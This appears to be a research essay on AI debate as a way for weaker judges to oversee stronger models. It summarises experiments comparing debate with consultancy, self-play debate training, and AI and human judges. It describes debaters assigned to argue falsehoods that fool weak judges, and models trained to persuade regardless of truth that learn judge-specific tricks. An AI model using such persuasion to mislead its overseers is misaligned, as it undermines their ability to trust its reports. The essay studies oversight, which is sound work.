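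A chatbot's list of pros and cons is also a single text without opposed rewards, so the equilibrium argument doesn't cover it. Nie and colleagues avoided the cancellation by scoring each reply on how little either player could gain by changing strategy. A computer can calculate that gain exactly for a small table of payoffs, but a disputed research finding has no such table. Researchers could instead reward each half of the list separately, which would turn the reply into a very short debate.

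The number of rivals therefore depends on how researchers divide the rewards. Irving and colleagues considered treating each statement as the work of a separate player, so that whoever made Alice's seventh statement would have no reason to defend a lie in her second. The judge would then have to score each exchange during the debate, which may be much harder than choosing an overall winner.

Separate rewards also let training correct for a role that wins more often. If critics win 70% of debates, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a critic averages 0.4. Liu and colleagues subtract each role's running average from its reward, so a critic's win counts for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. Without this correction, their model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the same correction, and *GameSmith* (2026) also subtracts an estimate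 of how good the player's current position is. These corrections affect only what the model learns, so if the judge favours whoever speaks last, the verdicts will still be biased.

### Why hire two advocates?

Economists have a separate argument for dividing the work, based on effort rather than lying. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks why courts and governments so often employ people to argue for one side instead of asking someone neutral to investigate both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the earlier paper's model in a form that allows a small worked example.

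A town council is deciding whether to raise a road's speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. It wants a search for evidence on each side. It will raise the limit if the searches find evidence only for raising it, lower it if they find evidence only for lowering it, and otherwise leave it alone. Each search takes $100 worth of effort from the person who does it and has a one-in-four chance of success, independently of the other. The council can see the evidence, but it can only offer a bonus that depends on the final decision, not on the evidence or on how hard anyone worked.

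Suppose the council hires a single researcher, who receives a bonus if the limit changes in either direction. Searching one side gives a 25% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides gives a chance of 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%, because the limit stays the same if both searches succeed. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $800 to make that search worth $100 of effort. With an $800 bonus, the council pays 37.5% of $800, or $300, on average.

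Now suppose the council hires two advocates, one who earns a bonus only if the limit goes up and another only if it goes down. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of ¼ × ¾, or 18.75%. An advocate who doesn't search cannot win, so a bonus of about $533 is enough to make searching worthwhile. On average, the council pays the two a total of $200, which is what their effort is worth.

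The difference grows as evidence becomes easier to find.

| Chance that each search succeeds | Average cost of one researcher | Average cost of two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $225 | $200 |
| 25% | $300 | $200 |
| 40% | $600 | $200 |
| 50% | No bonus is large enough | $200 |

When each search has a 50% chance of success, a researcher who has searched one side gains nothing by searching the other, because the second search is as likely to lose the bonus as to earn it. More generally, if each search succeeds with probability x, the second search raises a single researcher's chance of a bonus by x(1 − 2x). An advocate's search raises the advocate's chance by x(1 − x), which is always larger.

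Training rewards cost nothing, so saving money on them is irrelevant to AI debate, but the incentives they create still matter. If researchers rewarded a model whenever it moved the judge's opinion in either direction, it could learn to stop after finding one good argument. A model becomes two advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's sense when the text it writes for each side earns a reward only if that side wins. Self-play with opposed rewards meets this condition even though both sides use the same weights.

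Two prompted copies with fixed weights don't meet this condition, because neither is rewarded based on the verdict, but they may not need to. The council's members won't search unless they are rewarded, whereas a model that reliably follows instructions might search both sides as carefully as it can without a reward. For such a model, the economic argument gives no reason to prefer a debate to simply asking for both cases.

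The model also assumes that nobody can invent or hide evidence. Debaters who write arguments can do both, so an advocate's incentive to search hard is also an incentive to fabricate.

Beniers and colleagues added the timing of the advocates' searches to the model, and their result applies to debates in which the critic replies to the proposer. Suppose the advocate for a higher limit has already found evidence. Her opponent can no longer get the limit lowered, only keep it where it is. If the council pays nothing for that outcome, he will stop looking. When the advocates search one after the other, the council can adjust the second one's contract to what the first one found, and pay him for keeping the limit unchanged. Likewise, a critic should be able to win by defeating the proposer's argument, without establishing a rival answer.

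*Partisan Advocates* extends this line of work and finds that people who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. A council can hire one person who wants faster traffic and another who wants safer streets. Two copies of a model have the same leanings, so if they favour one answer, the copy assigned to the other side may need a stronger incentive to argue well.

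### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In a self-debate with assigned sides, at least one debater usually argues for something the model doesn't believe. Experiments on human groups suggest that listeners respond differently when an opponent doesn't believe the position they're arguing. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of these experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

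In the earlier experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that appeared to come from the other three but had been written in advance by the researchers. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in one condition, sincerely argued for a high award in another, and in another argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

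Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons to support their initial view.

The later experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when they believe the case. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same scripted comments in every condition. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whom an experimenter had asked to argue the view. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned view, knew that they disagreed with it, or didn't know their real opinion. Participants then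 proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, while the three devil's advocate conditions didn't differ significantly. Even when the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned view, the advocate had less effect than the sincere dissenter. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

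Other experiments found more benefit in assigned dissent. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate. But in a review of such work, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that a devil's advocate also reduced the bias, though less than real disagreement did. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* cites earlier research in which groups performed better with devil's advocates than when they relied on experts without any conflict.

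Real and assigned dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked groups of three to divide money between two options over several decisions. Groups whose members disagreed from the start and also appointed a devil's advocate were less likely to keep backing a losing option. By analogy, assigning sides might work better with two models that really disagree than with two copies of one model, but a study of human groups is weak evidence for that.

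Nemeth and colleagues' results apply best to a human judge who already has an opinion and knows that the debaters are playing assigned roles. Such a judge might use the debate to defend that opinion instead of reconsidering it. But the participants were members of a group, not outside judges, and the researchers measured thoughts and solutions, not how often anyone reached a correct verdict. An AI judge might not react to sincerity at all, particularly if it reads only the arguments and isn't told how the debaters got their sides.

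The researchers' scripts also spared Nemeth's devil's advocates from having to come up with their own arguments, which a model debating itself must do. The critic of the leap-year function, for example, has to think of the year 2000 without help.

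## Does a judge decide better after hearing both sides from one model?

Even if the critic does think of the year 2000, the debate helps only if the judge rules more accurately. Researchers usually test this with questions whose answers they already know. They assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, then count how often the judge picks the true one. Judges have done clearly better in some of these experiments and slightly worse in others.

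### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The first attempts to help judges by showing them both sides failed. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments written by people, not models. Writers who knew a long story produced one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole story answered no more accurately after seeing both arguments. Adding a round of rebuttals in a second experiment didn't help either, although just showing judges selected passages from the story did.

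*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stories from the same collection but let the debates run longer. The main debaters were again people, two to a debate, who quoted from a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the consultant was given the wrong answer to defend half the time. In human debates, 46% of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, while in human consultancies 52% came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. More skilful debaters should make fewer mistakes, whereas more skilful consultants should be better at hiding evidence.

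In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models instead of people as the debaters. Both debaters were usually copies of one model, although different models debated each other in a tournament that rated their persuasiveness. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

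In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, again mostly with two copies of one model. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also clearly beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but this second comparison gave mixed results on the other tasks.

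### What a quotation does for the judge

Suppose two debaters disagree about why a captain in a story turns his ship back to port. One says the captain feared a storm and quotes the line "the sky to the west had gone black". The other says the captain had learned that his brother was on the island behind them, and quotes an earlier passage in which he gives the order to turn under a clear sky. A judge who has never seen the story can work out from these two quotes that the storm came too late to be the reason.

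The judge started with almost no information, so nearly any relevant passage helps. The quotations are also hard to fake, at least when the experimenters' software checks them against the text and marks the genuine ones. This makes a debate over a hidden story similar to the 2018 game with handwritten digits, where the liar couldn't invent pixels. But Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes credited unverified quotations even when warned about them, so the protection depends on the judge paying attention to the marks.

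An opponent is especially useful here because the easiest way to mislead someone about a text is to leave part of it out. A consultant can do this without lying, for example by quoting only the black sky. In a debate, the other side can supply the missing passage and needs no special insight to find it.

In self-debate, both copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge, but both can find the order to turn back in the text they have just read. They could still both miss it by misreading the text in the same way. Experiments with hidden texts therefore avoid much of what might go wrong when a model debates itself, so their good results are weak evidence about questions where the debaters must rely on what they already know. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also used hidden stories.

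Kenton and colleagues moved to other tasks for a related reason. Giving the debaters a private text is a convenient way to imitate the gap between a very capable AI system and its human supervisors, but it captures only a small part of that gap. Such a system would also differ from its supervisors in reasoning, creativity and general knowledge.

### A few fact-checks can make things worse

A judge who can't read the text might at least have some of the claims looked up. In a 2026 experiment, this often misled the judge.

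The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unresolved disputes. There were 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, read the relevant description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It saw only the debate, but could ask a separate copy of the larger model whether the description supported a particular claim. That copy was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

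| Checks allowed | Debates the liar won before the larger judge | Debates the liar won before the smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| One | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| Two | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| Five | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, tried on only 39 debates and only with the larger judge, the liar never won.

Most of the larger judge's new mistakes came from bad answers by the checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether, according to the text, a government body had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest debater look unreliable even though it was basically accurate. The smaller judge usually went wrong by asking about a true but irrelevant statement from the liar, getting a "yes", and concluding that the liar had the better case.

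A more careful checker would avoid many mistakes of the first kind. The second kind is more worrying because a human judge could easily make it too, after looking up one fact in a long argument. In the leap-year debate, for instance, a judge could confirm the proposer's statement that 1900 wasn't a leap year and approve the function on that basis.

With no checks, the liar won only 1.9% of the time, which looks almost suspiciously low. The larger judge knew nothing about these continents, so it must have relied on the arguments or on clues in the answers. In the experimenter's example, the right answer mentions a 60% loss of toll revenue and iron output in "Year 6", while the wrong one contains no figures. The experiment never had the judge choose between the two answers without the debate, so we can't tell how much the debate contributed.

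### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues made the debates difficult to judge by choosing technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, exascale computing and mirror-image molecules, rather than by hiding a text from the judge. For each of ten topics, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair.

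Participants first said which of two broader statements they believed, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. About half believed the true statement and half the false one. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they chose and rated again. Each person judged only one debate, so their verdict couldn't be affected by what they had learned from another.

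The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. Of these, 92 took part in the basic debate experiment. Before the debate, 38 of them were right (41.3%), and afterwards 53 were (57.6%). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. The improvement was statistically significant even after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Another 80 people talked to a consultant instead. The number who were right fell from 41 to 39, but the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than the debate produced.

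The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group started well below 50%, which left unusual room for improvement, and its final result of 53 right out of 92 is close enough to half that it could be due to chance. Another 232 people in the study read the same kind of debate and recorded a verdict before discussing it with others. When they are included, the number of correct verdicts rises from 157 out of 324 (48.5%) before the debate to 190 (58.6%) after it. That is well above chance, although the judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

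Part of the design favoured the honest side. Each copy had to keep to a consistent line of argument, so the one defending the false statement about American policy also had to defend the false general belief and deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. It argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Its opponent could reply with Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. In the 2018 experiment with digits, a liar who had to commit to a particular falsehood did worse than one who stayed vague, and the same may be true here.

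The consultancy and debate conditions also differed in more than the number of speakers. People in the consultancy condition could question the model, while people in the debate condition only read what the two copies had written. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no subject expert checked them.

The debaters could argue however they liked within the word limit. Unlike those of the prime-counting game, the rules did not make them narrow their dispute to one point that a layperson could check. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of free-form debate.

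Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned anything beyond the claim they had read about. Another 89 participants read one debate and then judged a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The participants were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the people who judged the original claim. The margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so this could still be luck.

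### People who have already made up their minds

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. They surveyed 650 people about it and selected 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics. These 68 people judged 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

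Both debaters were copies of GPT-4o. They could cite reference sources, so this experiment falls somewhere between a debate about a hidden story and a debate from general knowledge. Judges could question the debaters between rounds.

Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report the largest benefit for people with mainstream beliefs, who were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference for sceptics was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

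Debate helped mainstream judges, who already accepted the science, about as much as it helped sceptics. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics' from 62.0% to 69.0%. Consultancy, however, lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by more than seven points and raised that of sceptics by five. When a consultant argued against a correct answer that a judge had given, mainstream judges kept their answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics, perhaps because sceptics were warier of an authoritative voice on this subject.

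Debate also gave judges a better sense of how confident to be. Researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

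Each participant judged many claims, so the 448 debates are weaker evidence than if a different person had judged each one. But Rahman and colleagues used a different model, topic and type of participant from Carro and colleagues, and both groups found that debate helped in the same way.

### Correct answers that survive

A judge's accuracy can rise because debate corrects wrong answers or because it changes few right answers to wrong ones. Converting the reported percentages back into counts can separate these two effects.

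| Judges | Format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on unfamiliar science | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| People on unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Mainstream judges on COVID-19 | Debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges on COVID-19 | Consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) | 63.4% → 55.9% |
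| Claude Sonnet 4 on unfamiliar science | Debate | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 7 of 30 (23%) | 22 of 162 (14%) | 84.4% → 76.6% |

In both human experiments, consultants corrected wrong answers about as often as debates did, but consultants also talked people out of many right answers, which debates seldom did. When someone already has the right answer, a consultant assigned the wrong side argues against it unopposed, whereas in a debate a second copy of the model defends it.

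This suggests that debate protects people from a misleading adviser more than it helps them discover the truth. Its advantage therefore depends on how often the adviser is misleading. In open consultancy, a model that was usually right would talk fewer people out of correct answers, so debate would have a smaller advantage.

### Why AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges, first without telling them what to believe. The results varied widely between models.

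| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the fall for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 just missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.068). Consultancy also made Sonnet less accurate, by a statistically significant margin of nearly eight points.

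One reason AI judges gained less is that they started with more to lose. The true statements were probably in their training data, and most of them were right about 85% of the time or more before reading a word of debate. Let q be a judge's accuracy beforehand, c the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the debate spoils. Accuracy then changes by

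(1 − q) × c − q × h

At q = 0.85, the judge has almost six right answers for every wrong one, so c has to be almost six times h for the judge to break even. Sonnet lost about one in ten of its right answers, the same proportion as the human judges. It corrected a larger share of its wrong answers, 18%, but still got worse overall because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

If Sonnet had started at 41.3% with the same values of c and h, it would have gained about six points. The human judges, starting at Sonnet's 85.3%, would have lost about four. These estimates are rough because the questions a judge gets wrong at 85% are likely to be the hard ones, which would change the rates. But they suggest that much of the difference between human and AI judges comes from what they already knew. The same arithmetic helps explain the results on the hidden stories, where judges without a debate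 were close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

A judge's prior knowledge can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 started from almost the same accuracy as Sonnet and improved. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them. This fits a 2024 finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate could lower accuracy both for judges much weaker than the debaters and for a judge that was the same model as the debaters. But GPT-5.2 is stronger than Sonnet 4, so it was presumably even closer in ability to Claude Opus 4.5. Its gain seems more likely to come from better judgement about arguments than from a larger gap in ability.

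The studies agree more about very weak judges, which tend to do poorly with debate. Gemma ended up no better than chance, and the two other small models in the study also became less accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only for judges above a certain level of ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which used debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' capability made little difference. In the experiment with fictional continents, the liar fooled the smaller judge about ten times as often as the larger one when no checks were allowed.

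A weak judge can also respond to things unrelated to the argument. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges favoured longer arguments and were influenced by an answer's position. They reduced the length bias by enforcing word limits. Carro and colleagues limited the length of each turn and showed every debate to the AI judges in both orders.

### Giving an AI judge a false belief

The high starting scores left Carro and colleagues with few mistaken AI judges to study, so they created some. They told models to answer as someone who held either the true or the false general belief, but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons.

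With these instructions, debate raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 copies that started with the true belief from 91.4% to 93.4% and lowered the accuracy of those that started with the false one from 13.1% to 8.1%, though neither change was significant by itself. GPT-5.2 showed the same split, and the accuracy of its copies with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, debate raised the accuracy of copies with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

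People who began with the wrong general belief improved more than any of these, from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy. With so few participants, this gain wasn't statistically significant on its own, and they were still wrong more often than right.

The AI judges may not have believed anything false. Sonnet was right 85% of the time before the researchers told it to take a mistaken person's point of view, so it may have just been playing that role. In a debate, it could draw material for the role from the debater arguing for the false answer. A consultant arguing for the truth offered none, which may be why consultancy raised the accuracy of Sonnet's misinformed copies from 11% to 21%.

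Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar technique. They gave AI judges the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of human participants. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without profiles and 70.1% for people. The two studies gave their judges different instructions, subjects and debaters, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. A judge's prior beliefs can also distort the measurement of whether oversight works at all. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues raise this problem about earlier experiments in their paper *Confirmation Bias*.

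### Several judges instead of one

If one judge is right slightly more often than not, several voting together should do better. When three independent judges are each right with probability p, a majority of them is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

After reading a debate, the 324 human judges were right 58.6% of the time. If three such judges voted independently, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of the groups, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the 62.5% to 65.3%.

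Discussion did not make people's verdicts more accurate. A group of 127 people discussed their verdicts in small online chat rooms for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, the formula puts the majority's accuracy at 35.2%. The formula also assumes that judges err independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Carro and colleagues built panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies the true general belief and others the false one. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy after debate, and seven copies did no better than three. When panels of three had to discuss the case until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority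 tended to switch to the majority's answer, and in panels free to disagree, those with the right answer switched somewhat more often than those with the wrong one.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Sonnet fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, with each judge playing a person of a particular religion, gender and political affiliation, so the improvement might have come from the personas rather than the mix of models.

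### The missing comparison with two models

That contrast between panels is the closest any of these studies comes to testing one model against several, but it compares judges. None of them tests whether a judge decides better when the debaters are copies of one model or different models. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides, Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the study of fictional continents used two copies of Llama. In the earliest studies, the main debaters were people. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had different models debate each other, but only to rate their persuasiveness.

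Comparing one study with another can't show whether a judge decides better when one model argues both sides. Human accuracy rose by 16 points in the basic experiment with Opus and by seven with GPT-4o, but the questions, sources, participants and rules also differed. A proper test would keep the questions and the judge the same and replace one of the model's two copies with a different model of equal strength. Each model would also have to argue both sides, so that a difference in their skill at defending true or false answers isn't mistaken for a benefit of using two different models.

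Even that test might miss the main danger of self-debate if the researchers still assigned the sides. In all these experiments, one debater was given the true answer and told to defend it. Its knowledge still affected how well it argued, as the honest debaters' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' study show, but it never had to discover that the other side was wrong. If researchers had assigned the sides in the leap-year example, they would have told the critic "this function is wrong for the year 2000" and asked it only to argue for that claim.

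## Do the two sides need to answer each other?

Unlike consultancy, a debate gives the judge a case for the other side and each side's replies to the other. The replies may not be needed. In the leap-year example, the critic could simply write "this fails for 2000". If the judge would reach the same verdict from that objection alone, the rest of the exchange is unnecessary. Researchers can test this by removing the replies and seeing whether the verdicts change.

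### Training a model to win arguments about stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael made this comparison in 2024, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They mainly wanted to know whether a judge becomes more accurate as a model learns to win debates. They say the only earlier attempt to train debaters for this purpose had shown no significant gain.

The debates were about stories hidden from the judge. One debater defended the right answer to a question, the other defended the most tempting wrong answer, and each gave two speeches. Both debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, which was first trained to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts because the unmodified model agreed 72% of the time with consultants, models that argue for one answer without an opponent.

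The model then practised against itself. At each turn, one side wrote two alternative speeches and the debate continued from both, so two turns produced four different endings. The judge stated its confidence in that side at each ending, and a speech's score was the average over the endings it led to. If two alternative speeches scored a and b, training taught the model to prefer the first with probability

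1 / (1 + e<sup>−7(a − b)</sup>)

Scores of 0.7 and 0.5 give about 80%. The formula doesn't include the right answer to the question, so the model learned only what persuaded the judge.

Before this practice, the model won 31% of its debates against versions from other stages of training. Afterwards it won 67%, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the model debated. A consultant trained in the same way went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge became no more accurate.

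After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

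### How much two separate cases achieve

The researchers then showed the judge the consultants' arguments in three ways and compared the results with debate.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Both cases, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both cases side by side (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Scoring both cases helps because a judge can find two opposite arguments convincing. Suppose one argument leaves the judge 80% confident that the captain turned back because of a storm, and the other leaves it 90% confident that he turned back for his brother. The judge would accept either argument if it saw only that one, but comparing the two scores favours the explanation about his brother.

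Double consultancy, in which neither side answers the other, closed seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between consultancy and debate. The remaining two points may not come from the replies, because the debaters and consultants had also been trained differently. To check whether the replies matter, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give just one speech each. Judges were as accurate after these one-speech debates as after the longer ones.

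A one-speech debate looks the same to the judge as double consultancy, since neither side has replied to the other. Yet from halfway through training, judges reached more accurate verdicts with models trained as debaters than with models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have improved the arguments, even when the two sides never answered each other. One likely reason is that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so the model gains less by making it.

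The replies were often poor. In one debate about why a family was travelling through space, each side used its second speech to accuse the other of misreading a character's words. A judge who hasn't read the story has little basis for deciding which accusation is right.

Debate's remaining advantage was mostly on difficult questions. On questions where the model, before its self-play training, would have chosen to defend the right answer, judges were right 82.5% of the time after debate and 82.2% after double consultancy. On those where it would have chosen the wrong answer, judges were right 65.7% of the time after debate and 62.0% after double consultancy. This is encouraging for self-debate, although the researchers had again assigned one copy of the model to defend the truth.

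### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed that help in May 2026. Their proposer wrote its own answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and their critic decided whether to agree with it. The same model played both roles in these self-debates, and a weaker model from the same family acted as judge. The proposer, critic and judge could all see the whole problem.

The instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review, in which both sides could win if the answer was right and the critic said so. Julian Michael, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, objected in a comment that this was "a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial. Their results are therefore evidence about the value of a second look at an answer, and weaker evidence about adversarial debate.

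They scored the judges with macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In June, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems to the original five pairings of debater and judge.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Answer and its defence (consultancy) | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
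| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
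| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) in three of the original five pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. In ordinary accuracy, the three gains were 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points. The larger Qwen pair's gain on code fell from 14 points to 7.3 when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so 7.3 is the safer estimate.

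Comparing debate only with consultancy can be misleading. In mathematics, debate beat consultancy by about six points for gpt-oss, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so the critic did little more than undo the harm done by the proposer's defence of its own work.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges rejecting wrong answers. With Gemini, the judge approved a wrong answer on 8.3% of puzzles, down from 18.3% with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2024. In their study, debate gave judges little or no overall advantage over open consultancy, but it made them much better at noticing when the stronger model was wrong.

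Critiques also helped when they agreed with the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of the correct answers when it saw only the answers, but almost none after it read a critique, because the critic had usually said they were right. A critic told to attack every answer couldn't have said so.

### Why some judges gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

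A critic can help without being especially good. The published counts imply that Opus 4.6 objected to only 49% of its own wrong answers and gpt-oss-120B to 47%. Opus still helped its judge, which was less reliable overall without a critic. The gpt-oss judge was already about as good as its critic, so it had nothing to gain from the critic's objections. Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to make a critic useful.

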